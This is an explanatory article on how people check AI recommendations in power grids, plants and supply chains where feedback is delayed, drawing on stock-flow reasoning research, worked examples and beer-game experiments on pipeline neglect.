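# Human checking of AI recommendations in complex systems with delayed feedback

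## What is being checked, and why delay makes it hard

People control power grids, chemical plants and supply chains from a distance, and the effects of their actions often appear late. Software increasingly helps by forecasting demand, computing what might go wrong and proposing a remedy, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. The proposed remedy is the recommendation, and the person is the checker. This arrangement relies on a competent person noticing when the software is wrong. How often that happens depends on the software, the person and the system, because when a mistake takes a day or a season to show, the checker has little evidence of it when deciding.

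At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, for example, operators check each evening whether the next day's power flows will stay within the limits of the lines. The grid must keep working even if any single element fails, a rule engineers call N-1. If a line would carry too much power, operators can sometimes relieve it by rearranging the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. This is far cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many possible arrangements to try by hand.

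*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the software TenneT built for the search. Its first version covered nine substations in a part of the grid where requests to connect solar parks had risen sharply. The tool tests substation arrangements against the next day's forecast and shows the operator a table of strategies, each a schedule of arrangements for the whole day. For each strategy, the table lists the heaviest line loading in each hour and the switching required. Operators can wait about an hour for the computation. In the first deployment, they worked from a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the tool retested against each day's forecast, because a new set of plans every evening would have been too much to absorb.

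*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proposes plans to an operator, who makes every decision and carries it out. The result becomes known over the following day, and only partly. If no line fails, the operator never learns whether the chosen plan would have survived a failure, which was much of the reason for choosing it.

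### Stocks, loops and what is already on its way

The same small vocabulary describes systems as different as grids, reactors and warehouses. It comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling how accumulation and feedback make things change over time. Most of it appears in *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001).

A **stock** is a quantity that builds up or runs down, and **flows** are the rates that fill and drain it. Sterman's illustration is a bathtub, where the water is the stock and the tap and drain set the flows:

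stock now = stock at the start + everything that has flowed in − everything that has flowed out

Inventory in a warehouse follows the same equation. So does the heat in a power line, which the current adds and the air removes. Since a stock changes only through its flows, an intervention on a flow changes the stock gradually. This is why a power line can tolerate a brief overload. The article *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* describes stocks as the source of a system's inertia and memory.

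A **feedback loop** is a chain of causes in which an action changes the system and the change alters later actions. A balancing loop works against change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. A reinforcing loop amplifies change, as when the buyers of a new product recommend it to friends, who buy it and recommend it in turn. Sterman traces all dynamics to these two types of loop, but a real system can contain thousands of them. He holds that once several interact, people generally can't work out the result by intuition and need a simulation.

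**Delay** is the time between an action and its effect, or between an effect and when someone can observe it. A shower that takes ten seconds to warm up has the first kind of delay. A monthly electricity bill involves the second kind, because a heater left on by mistake uses power immediately but the householder finds out weeks later.

The **pipeline** consists of actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived. In the shower, it is the hot water still in the pipe, and a bather who forgets about it turns the tap again and gets scalded. Sterman describes a general pattern in which decision makers keep correcting long after they have done enough. A checker can make the same mistake when judging a machine's advice. Suppose a planner wants 1,000 units in stock, has 600 on the shelf and 500 on order, and expects to sell 100 before the delivery comes. Software that recommends ordering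 nothing is right, but to a checker who looks only at the shelf, it seems to have missed a shortage of 400 units.

A **mental model** is a person's picture of what causes what. Someone who turns a thermostat to its maximum to warm a room faster is treating it like a tap that controls the flow of heat, but in most homes it only switches the heating on and off to reach a set temperature. An operator who works with AI needs several mental models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists models of the infrastructure, the AI's capabilities and limits, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and the way colleagues' decisions affect one another.

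### Facts, predicted effect and outcome

Checking a recommendation can mean examining the facts it is based on, its expected effect, or the outcome once it is known. These become available at different times and require different kinds of evidence.

A checker can verify facts now, such as which breakers are open, which line is out for maintenance, and how much stock the planner has already ordered. In GridOptions, the operator chooses the day and version of the data to load, and every later screen depends on that choice. If the file is out of date, the operator may not notice this factual error even when reading the later tables carefully. Forecasts can be only partly checked in advance, because a checker can confirm that the tool used the latest forecast of sunshine, for example, but not that the forecast is accurate.

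The predicted effect is a claim about what will happen if someone carries out the action. A checker can test it beforehand only against a model, which may be the tool's own, an independent simulation or the checker's mental model. Even a very good answer can depend on a model, as work at TenneT shows. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) searched for 24-hour switching plans that kept four things low: the worst line loading, the complexity of the arrangement, the number of changes, and the hours spent away from the standard layout. On real data from a highly congested day, their exact method found every best trade-off within its limits on switching and complexity in less than three minutes, after preliminary power-flow calculations. It also found plans with little switching and no computed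 overload that had been missed by an evolutionary search, which improves candidate plans by recombining and altering them.

The completeness is a mathematical property of the model, which treats the forecasts as fixed and uses a simplified calculation of power flow. Groeneveld and colleagues state that finding no overloads with this calculation does not certify a plan for voltage, dynamic stability or the protection equipment. GridOptions partly addresses this by recalculating its proposed strategies with the fuller simulator that operators use in daily work. This can expose errors caused by the simplification, but not errors in the forecasts, because both calculations use the same ones.

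The actual outcome settles some questions that no model can. In their description of GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues note that day-ahead data are usually flawed, and they list later re-evaluation of strategies on real-time data as a possible extension. This would help with the next decision but would come too late for the one already made.

If an action took effect at once and were easy to undo, a checker could confirm the facts, try the action and watch the result, and a model would be useful but not necessary. As the delay grows, the facts gathered at the time of decision describe less of the situation in which the action will take effect, and the outcome arrives too late to reverse the choice. The checker must then rely more on the predicted effect, which they cannot confirm by observation.

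One response is to wait before committing to a plan. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) had operators think aloud as they worked in two sessions in TenneT's control room. The researchers found that as real time approaches, forecasts become less uncertain but time pressure rises. They therefore suggest that operators use the day ahead to explore without committing themselves, build a robust set of plans during the day, and settle on a single plan only in real time.

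It also has a limit. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the "Last Time To Decide" as

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

where the lead time is how long the action needs to take effect. Say a line will overheat and disconnect itself at 14:00. If a switching action needs five minutes, the operator can watch the real flows until 13:55. If the only remedy is a power station that needs two hours to start, the decision falls at noon and rests on a forecast. The slower the remedy, the more of the check has to go through a model.

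Facts still matter in slow systems, but more of them concern what is in the pipeline, which is easy to overlook. When lead times are long, a planner who verifies the shelf count but forgets the open orders has checked the smaller part of the inventory position.

### Two errors

A checker can make two opposite errors. **Wrong acceptance** means acting on a bad recommendation, which the literature on automation calls a commission error. **Wrong rejection** means refusing a good recommendation or changing it for the worse. In the 2025 evaluation, Viebahn and colleagues discuss over- and under-reliance, habits that produce these errors over many decisions. They credit GridOptions with reducing both habits because it presents evidence for and against several options, although their test included no poor solutions from the tool. An operator given several options can still pick a bad plan or pass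 over a good one for something worse.

The checker's choice must be judged good or bad by the information and alternatives available at the time. Unexpected weather can make a sound switching plan fail or let a reckless one succeed. Longer delays leave more time for such chance events, so the outcome becomes a poorer guide to whether the checker was right.

### Advice and automatic action

GridOptions gives advice, and nothing happens until a person chooses. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, instead lets its Optimizer Autopilot act on its own. The tool handles control energy, the extra power that Swissgrid activates to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz when generation and consumption differ. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's own blog, Steiner explains that the AI estimates how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects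 the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check and categorise the results.

The tool began as decision support, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time to use. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, then put a fully automatic version into operation between January and May 2025. Some of the earlier neglect was probably wrong rejection, but Steiner's account doesn't show how much. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs, excluding the power reserve and certain shared costs, fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. It attributes the drop mainly to the Autopilot and better purchasing processes, but doesn't separate their effects.

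When a system acts automatically, people review its actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand, so they can correct later actions but can't stop the one they are reviewing. In the highly automated rail systems that Mussi and colleagues describe, software reschedules the trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds.

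Reviewing actions after they are taken therefore suits systems where results arrive quickly. The number of actions taken before the first result arrives is roughly the delay divided by the interval between actions. If an automatic ordering system places one order a day with a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver, it will have placed about 42 orders before the first delivery arrives, and a fault in its ordering rule could have affected all of them. Requiring approval before each order avoids this build-up only if the checker can spot the fault from the predicted outcome.

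Grid companies differ on how much autonomy to give AI. PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, held a summit on AI in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

### How long the delays are

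Electricity responds almost instantly to a switch. The long delays in grid operation come from deciding ahead of need, and their length depends on the layer of control. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes the layers at RTE, the French grid operator. Protection equipment works in milliseconds and automatic controllers, each covering about ten substations, work in seconds, so a person has no time to approve actions in either layer. The optimisation above them works over minutes to days.

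Checkers have more time to deliberate in some other networks and less in others. The figures below measure different things, so they are more reliable as a guide to the time available to a checker than as a ranking of the sectors.

| Setting | Time scale | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Milliseconds | Automatic response | Parisot |
| Grid area control | Seconds | Automatic response | Parisot |
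| Grid congestion planning | Up to 24 hours | Forecast horizon of the advice | Viebahn and colleagues |
| Rail rescheduling | Minutes to a few hours | Time available for a decision | Mussi and colleagues |
| Air traffic flow planning | Up to seven days | Planning before the day of flight | Leyli-abadi and colleagues |
| Process improvement in firms | A few months to several years | Time to halve the defects | Sterman |

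In a chemical plant the delay is largely physical, and it varies too much between units for a single figure to describe the sector. The average time material spends in a vessel is the vessel's volume divided by the throughput, so a tank that holds 60 cubic metres and passes 20 an hour has an average stay of three hours. If the contents mix well, a change in the composition of the feed has about 63 percent of its final effect at the outlet after three hours, and about 95 percent after nine. Several vessels in a row lengthen the delay, as does waiting for a laboratory to analyse samples. An operator who sees little change after one hour cannot yet conclude that the adjustment failed.

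Supply chains add delays from transport and manufacture, so the time between order and delivery (the lead time) depends on the product and the supplier. When the order rate and lead time are constant, the number of units on order equals the order rate multiplied by the lead time. A company that orders 100 units a week from a supplier with a six-week lead time therefore has 600 units on order at any moment, and those units still arrive if demand drops.

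The last row of the table concerns learning. Sterman cites a 1988 study that measured how long firms took to halve the defects a process produced. This took as little as a few months for simple processes with short cycles, such as reducing operator error in a job shop, but several years or more for product development, where each attempt takes far longer to show its result.

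## How people reason about accumulation and chains of causes

To judge the predicted effect of a recommendation, a checker needs a mental model that handles accumulation correctly. The bathtub equation comes down to a short rule. Over any period,

change in stock = inflow − outflow

A stock rises whenever more flows in than out, even while the inflow is shrinking, and it stops rising only when the inflow has dropped to the level of the outflow. Applying this rule doesn't require calculus, yet many people with years of mathematical training get it wrong on simple problems. Researchers call this error **stock-flow failure**.

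Most of the evidence comes from short exercises that students did on paper or on a screen. None of the participants had advice from a machine. The exercises test whether people can work out how a stock will change, which is only one part of checking a recommendation.

### The department store task

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph with two jagged lines. One line showed how many people entered a department store each minute for half an hour, and the other showed how many left. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

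The first two questions were when the most people entered and when the most people left. Answering them only required finding the peak of each line, at minutes 4 and 21, and 96% of the students answered the first correctly and 95% the second.

For the other two questions, students had to say when the store held the most people and when it held the fewest. More people enter than leave until minute 13, where the lines cross, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13. It must be emptiest at either the start or the end. The area between the lines represents the number of people gained before the crossing and lost after it. The area after the crossing is twice as large, so the store ends with fewer people than it started with and is emptiest at minute 30. Only 44% of the students found the fullest minute, and only 31% found the emptiest.

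Many participants gave the same wrong answers. Asked when the store was fullest, 29% chose minute 8, when arrivals exceed departures by the most. The store is filling fastest then, but it keeps filling for another five minutes. Asked when it was emptiest, 30% chose minute 17, when departures exceed arrivals by the most. Another 17% ticked "can't be determined" on the first question, and 25% did so on the second.

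### Changing the display, the story and the incentive

Cronin and colleagues then varied the task to see whether something other than accumulation was causing the wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the two stock questions. The groups came from three universities, so comparisons are fair only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Version | People | Fullest | Emptiest |
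|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display (12 minutes of data) | Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| | Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| | Table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| | Written sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| Story | Store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| | Bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| | Distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| Incentive (first attempt) | None | 37 | 19% | 22% |
| | Leave early if correct | 32 | 16% | 13% |
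| Counting exercise first | No | 37 | 8% | 16% |
| | Yes | 37 | 27% | 38% |

The display experiment also made the task easier by using smaller numbers and 12 minutes of data instead of 30. With the line graph, people did not do significantly better on this version than on the original. No display was clearly better than the others, although bars came close to beating lines for identifying the fullest minute. With about 64 people in each of those groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

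The groups in the story experiment were too small to support firm conclusions. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, had compared the store and bank account stories in a larger sample of 81 students. Between 29% and 43% answered each stock question correctly, whichever story they read. Telling some students that researchers would inspect their answers and compare their university with others also made no difference.

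A familiar setting did seem to help in a different task. Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013), in *Managing our Debt*, showed 75 undergraduates a stock that rises and then levels off, and asked them to complete the inflow that would produce it. When the stock was a personal debt and the inflow was spending, 13 of 25 students correctly brought spending down to meet earnings. When the stock was carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, 2 of 25 brought emissions down to meet absorption. A third group had the climate version with a hint to think of emissions as spending, and 7 of 25 succeeded. The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning students at random, so differences between the students may explain part of the gap. Newell and colleagues suggest that people make repeated decisions about a debt over many weeks, whereas running a bath takes one decision, to turn off the tap.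 If so, operators may reason better about the stocks they manage every day than students did about a store.

In the incentive experiment, students in the rewarded group could leave as soon as all their answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. Their first attempts were no better than those of students without a reward. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers without explaining why they were wrong. Of the 27 students who got the fullest minute wrong, 4 corrected it on their second attempt. By the sixth attempt, 81% of the group had the right answer, perhaps partly by elimination, and the rest never found it.

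In the counting exercise, which was simpler still, ten people enter an empty store each minute and five leave, and students write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 students, 18 got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time, which is the net flow. On a new graph, none of the 18 later found the minute when the most people were inside, while about half of those who had counted correctly did. The exercise may have helped a little, but it mainly showed which students could add up a flow over time.

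### The correlation heuristic

People who choose the minute when filling is fastest as the fullest minute are using what Cronin and colleagues call the **correlation heuristic**. They assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, so that a rising inflow means a rising stock and a falling inflow means a falling one. This gives the right shape when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too, but it fails in most other cases. A government's debt, for example, keeps growing while its annual deficit shrinks, and falls only when there is a surplus.

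To see whether people apply the heuristic to a whole curve, the researchers asked another 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store under one of eight pairs of flows. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, but 83% did when both flows were constant and only 19% did when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

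People are more likely to use the heuristic when a peak is easy to see. Among people who got the fullest minute wrong in the display experiment, 44% of those with the line graph chose the minute with the greatest net inflow, compared with only 3% of those with the table. But the table didn't make people more successful. Most of those who got it wrong with the table answered that the minute could not be determined, so they seem to have had no other method when there was no obvious peak to pick.

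*Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows* (Spiller, 2019) found that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data depending on whether they see a graph of the total (the stock) or of its changes (the flow). For example, if an economy adds fewer jobs each year, a graph of total jobs still goes up, while a graph of jobs added goes down.

### A tank with a falling inflow

Suppose a tank holds 50 units, its drain removes 6 an hour, and an alarm sounds if the level passes 61. Over the next five hours, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 units flow in. At the end of the second hour, software recommends opening the drain further to remove 8 an hour.

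| Hour | Inflow | Level at end of hour, drain left at 6 | Level at end of hour, drain opened to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 62 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 62 | 58 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 54 |

The recommendation to open the drain is correct because in the third hour 8 units still come in and only 6 go out. Unless the drain is opened, the level rises to 62 and sets off the alarm. With the drain open, it stays at 60. The recommendation looks wrong to a checker who uses the correlation heuristic, because the inflow has already dropped and will keep dropping, so the checker expects the level to fall by itself. The checker can avoid wrongly rejecting the advice by comparing the inflow with the outflow instead of with the previous hour's inflow.

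Delay makes the advice look stranger. If the drain valve takes an hour to respond, someone must order the change at the end of the first hour, when the gauge reads 56 and the inflow is about to fall. An operator who waits until the gauge reads 60 will see it reach 62 before the drain opens. The same recommendation at the end of the fourth hour would be unnecessary, because the inflow is then dropping below 6 and the level will fall on its own.

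One group in the drawing experiment had this pattern, a constant outflow with an inflow that declined towards it, and 44% of them drew the stock incorrectly. A third of the wrong drawings, or about 15% of the group, showed the stock falling. People who think this way would probably refuse to open the drain. Nearly half of the wrong drawings showed the stock rising in a straight line. These students had the direction right but missed that the rise slows and stops. They might accept the advice and then leave the drain open too long.

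### How much of the failure comes from the task

Several researchers have argued that the exercises make people look worse at reasoning about accumulation than they are. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, object that the department store task is full of misleading cues. The opening questions draw attention to the peaks, the jagged lines emphasize them, and the "can't be determined" box suggests that a hard question has no answer. The task also doesn't say how many people were in the store at the start, so anyone trying to keep a running total has no starting number. The quick solution depends on noticing that the lines cross only once, which Hämäläinen and colleagues regard as a test of insight more than of accumulation.

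They rewrote the questionnaire with smoother lines, removed the box and the questions about peaks, and began by asking directly when the store was filling and when it was emptying. Of the Finnish engineering students who received this version, 81% answered that first question correctly. They were also far better than classmates with the original version at identifying the minute when the store was fullest (88% against 41%) and the minute when it was emptiest (72% against 24%). Students were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the changes very probably caused the improvement.

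One of their other versions kept the jagged lines and produced similarly high scores, but it had no control group. Another differed from that one mainly in asking about filling and emptying in two separate questions, and 58% found the fullest minute, compared with 57% with the original. If the box and the questions about peaks were the main problem, removing them should have helped in that version too.

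In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen also tested a version of the task without graphs. The 277 participants included students and members of the public. In the graph version, people saw the curve of a stock and had to draw flows that would produce it. Only 16% succeeded, but this rose to 40% when the researchers gave the starting number and drew the past outflow as a line instead of a single dot.

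When the problems used words and almost no numbers, 86% of the answers were correct on average. In one problem, a bath with a leaky drain has filled to the right level, and 98% of participants chose to close the tap a little rather than open it further or leave it alone. Fischer and Degen also found that some of the difficulty came from having to draw the answer. To hold a stock constant, the inflow and outflow must be equal, so their lines on a graph should coincide, but 22% of participants drew two parallel lines some distance apart.

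These results count only partly against the correlation heuristic. Fischer and Degen expected people to copy the stock's shape less often if the graph already showed an inflow falling while the stock rose, but such a graph did not raise the success rate. The hardest verbal problem was the one most like the tank. It asked what happens to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere when emissions are cut but stay above absorption. Seventy percent correctly answered that the concentration would keep rising, and the rest missed this even though the problem was in plain words.

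Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested one possible problem with the format, that people can't see which area between the lines is larger. They asked 957 people online to compare the areas in 18 versions of the graph, and about 98% of the judgements were correct. The same people then did the department store task, where 18% identified the minute with the most people in the store and 13% the minute with the fewest. Those who judged areas more accurately did no better on the task. This rules out poor perception of the areas as the explanation, but it doesn't answer Hämäläinen and colleagues, because the task kept the original questions and the tick box. Gonzalez and colleagues leave the effect of the wording open.

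Physical experience didn't remove the difficulty either. In *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments*, Groessler and Strohhecker (2012) had people pour a set amount of water through a funnel into a glass as quickly as possible. On average, they did no better than people doing comparable tasks on a computer or on paper.

In *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*, Fischer (2015) argued that format explains part of stock-flow failure, which fits the evidence better than saying it explains all of the failure or none. Most people know that a bath fills when more water runs in than out, but they often fail to recognise that the same rule applies when they have to work out the answer from graphs or numbers. Checkers usually face this harder version, because software tends to present flows as trends and numbers. The exact percentages can't be assumed to apply to checkers, though, because the participants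 were students and members of the public, not operators judging equipment they know.

### Longer chains of causes

A recommendation often affects more than one stock. Suppose the tank described above drains into a second tank, which also empties at 6 units an hour and so starts out steady. Opening the first drain to 8 units an hour makes the second tank rise by 2 units an hour. If it has room for only 5 more units, it overflows after two and a half hours. Advice that is right for the first tank can therefore be wrong for the plant, and a checker who traces its effects only as far as the first tank would accept it.

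People new to a system tend to stop early when they trace causes. *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure* (Aşık and Doğança Küçük, 2021) summarises a 2007 comparison of novices and experts by Hmelo-Silver and colleagues. Most of the differences between the groups concerned processes that were indirect or out of sight. Novices concentrated on direct causes and so had an incomplete picture of the whole. In the water cycle, for instance, learners may overlook groundwater because they can't see it. Similarly, players of the beer game, a simulated supply chain, tend to blame erratic customers for swings that delays in the chain have caused.

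People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the **illusion of explanatory depth** in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps in their knowledge. The illusion was stronger for devices than for facts or procedures. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can see or picture the parts of a device easily mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

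These were familiar household objects, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. The method is still useful there. A checker who feels sure about opening the drain could write down where the extra 2 units an hour will go, and would either trace them to the second tank or discover that they don't know what the drain feeds.

The stock-flow experiments show similar signs of overconfidence. Cronin and colleagues report that many students were highly confident in wrong answers, and that many in the incentive experiment reacted with disbelief when told of their mistakes. Aşık and Doğança Küçük had 40 trainee mathematics teachers in Turkey think aloud while solving the department store task. Six answered everything correctly at the first attempt, and eight more did so after learning that something was wrong. The researchers saw no sign of checking in 90% of the participants, though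 they would have missed any silent check. Some participants suspected an error but could not find it, including one who said, "I know the answer is not correct, but this is my answer."

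## How people control systems that respond late

Someone who misjudges a stock on paper might still manage it well in practice. People doing the department store task give their answers and have no chance to correct them, but a planner or operator can act, watch the result and correct the mistake. This works when the system responds quickly, but when the response takes weeks, people have to act again before they see what their earlier actions did, and they may correct the same problem several times.

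Researchers have studied how people control systems that respond late by putting them in charge of simulated businesses and natural resources. No participants received AI recommendations, and most received no advice at all, so the experiments mainly show how people decide for themselves. The results still matter for checking AI recommendations, because a checker who would have ordered too much will probably think that software ordering the right amount has ordered too little.

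### Replacing lost stock

Suppose a warehouse sells 10 units a week and its planner wants to keep 20 in stock. Goods arrive three weeks after the planner orders them. Each week a delivery comes in, 10 units go out, and the planner counts what is left and places a new order. Just before placing the new order, the planner normally has 20 units still on their way from the previous two weeks' orders. In week 1 a leak ruins 12 units and leaves 8 on the shelf.

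The planner decides to order enough to cover sales plus half the gap between the target and the shelf:

order = 10 + ½ × (20 − stock)

The gap is 12, so the planner orders 16. The extra units can't arrive before week 4, so the shelf still holds 8 in weeks 2 and 3, and the planner orders 16 again in both weeks. In week 4 the stock rises to 14 and the planner orders 13. By then the planner has ordered 21 extra units to replace a loss of 12. The stock overshoots to 29, the planner cuts orders sharply, and the stock later falls to about 13.

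To avoid this, the planner can subtract from the gap whatever is on order above the normal 20:

order = 10 + ½ × (20 − stock − extra on order)

The first order is still 16. In week 2 there are 26 units on order, 6 more than usual, so the gap shrinks from 12 to 6 and the order falls to 13. The next two orders are 11.5 and 10.75, and the stock returns to 20 without overshooting.

| Week | Stock, pipeline ignored | Order, pipeline ignored | Stock, pipeline counted | Order, pipeline counted |
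|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 10.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 29 | 5.5 | 19.3 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 9.3 | 19.9 | 10 |
| 13 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 20 | 10 |

Software could do this calculation, with a checker approving each order. In week 2 the shelf still holds 8 units, as in week 1, but the software has cut its order from 16 to 13. That seems too low to a checker who looks only at the shelf. If the checker raises the order to 16, the software will allow for the extra units and recommend only 10 in week 3. The shelf will still hold 8, so this correct recommendation will look even worse than the last. If the checker raises it to 16 as well, the stock will overshoot to 26, even if the software decides every order from then on.

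Counting the pipeline also makes it safe to act quickly. A planner who counts it can order the whole gap at once, with 22 units in week 1 and then 10 a week, and the stock is back at 20 by week 4. If the planner ignores the pipeline and orders the whole gap every week, the stock rises to 44 and then falls to zero.

### The beer game

MIT developed the beer game to teach management students how supply chains behave. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week the players ship the beer ordered from them, if they have enough, and decide how much to order themselves. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case a player owes but can't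 ship costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. He had the records of 48 games but discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to cost slightly more, so the reported costs are a little low. In every game, customers bought four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on.

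This one change caused large swings in all the games. The retailer's stock ran down first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's, and each player ordered more as the shortage reached them. Orders at the factory peaked around week 20 at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. When the beer came, shortages turned into surpluses and orders collapsed. Researchers call this growth in the swings from customer to factory the **bullwhip effect**.

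The teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simulated team that followed a simple ordering rule, using only the information that players had, would have spent $204. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players because Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing many of them on the same game, but this is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference.

To find out how players chose their orders, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's decisions. It is a more general version of the warehouse planner's rule:

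order = expected demand + α × (stock gap − β × extra on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the weight the player gives to the pipeline, where 1 means counting everything on order. A player with a β of 0 forgets about orders until they arrive. Sterman compares such a player to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet. The lowest possible order is zero.

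On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five players gave the pipeline more than two-thirds of its proper weight. In the warehouse example, a planner with a β of 0.34 would still overshoot, though only to about 25. Players also seemed to underestimate how long deliveries took. They aimed to have about 8 cases on order, when even the original demand of 4 a week required 16.

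Two of the factory players show how much the pipeline matters. One ignored it and tried to close 65% of the gap each week. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory ended up with as many as 69 cases in stock and few customers for them. The other player counted the whole pipeline and closed 35% of the gap each week. Although the distributor ordered up to 50 cases a week from this factory, the player began cutting orders before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on its way.

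After each game, the organisers asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a steep rise to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. But the warehouse planner knows demand exactly and still overshoots, so a better forecast wouldn't have been enough.

Sterman saw the bigger problem in markets such as commercial construction, where many companies invest at once and none knows how much the others have under way. He didn't think that real managers simply forget what they have ordered. A checker in a company can usually look up its open orders, but may be unable to see what suppliers or competitors have in the pipeline.

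### When demand never changes

In Sterman's version of the game, players might have ordered too much because they didn't know how much customers would buy next. *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, by Croson, Donohue and colleagues, removed this uncertainty. Customers bought four cases every week, and the researchers announced this in advance, quizzed players on it and displayed the figure on every screen. The chain started in balance, with no stock and no backlog, so players could have avoided all costs by ordering four cases every week.

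None of the ten teams kept its weekly orders close to four cases. Even after the researchers excluded the two most extreme teams, the factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. The median β was 0.08, so the typical player gave almost no weight to orders already in the pipeline.

Neglect of the pipeline explains why a disturbance would grow, but the players also started the disturbance themselves, as nothing outside the team had changed. Before seeing any change in their incoming orders, deliveries or stock, 72% had ordered something other than four cases, usually more. Several wrote afterwards that they knew four was best but doubted that their teammates knew it or would stick to it. Croson and colleagues call this danger **coordination risk**. Some players had wanted spare stock as protection, but this can bring about the very problem they feared, because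 they can only build up stock by ordering more than usual, and the supplier has nothing spare to send.

The researchers then tried three changes to find out how much each cause contributed. In the first version, they told everyone the best ordering rule, which was to keep stock plus orders at 16 cases (12 for the factory). In the second, they announced the rule, had a computer play the other three positions by it, and told the human player so. In the third, they didn't announce the rule but gave each player 12 cases of stock at the start. Forty students took part in each version.

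| Version | Typical variation in orders | Median α | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant demand only | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Rule announced, other players automated | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Spare stock at the start | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The variation is the standard deviation of a player's orders. The automated version's figure of 1.7 is best compared with the figures for retailers, who also faced steady orders. The figure was 3.9 for retailers with constant demand only and 2.5 for retailers who knew the rule. The difference between 2.5 and 1.7 could be due to chance.

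Orders became much steadier in all three versions, which supports the idea that worry about teammates had made them more erratic. Spare stock also reduced the median team cost from $9,151 to $1,890, although it would save less where storage is expensive. Croson and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by Su (2008) that coordination risk can produce the bullwhip effect even when orders arrive immediately and there are no outstanding orders to overlook.

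However, neglect of the pipeline hardly changed. None of the increases in β were statistically significant, even among players who had heard a rule that told them to count what was on order. Croson and colleagues point out that people also underweight the pipeline in tasks they do alone, so unreliable teammates can't be the only cause. One such task is the investment game in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), where one person decides how much capital a simulated economy should order.

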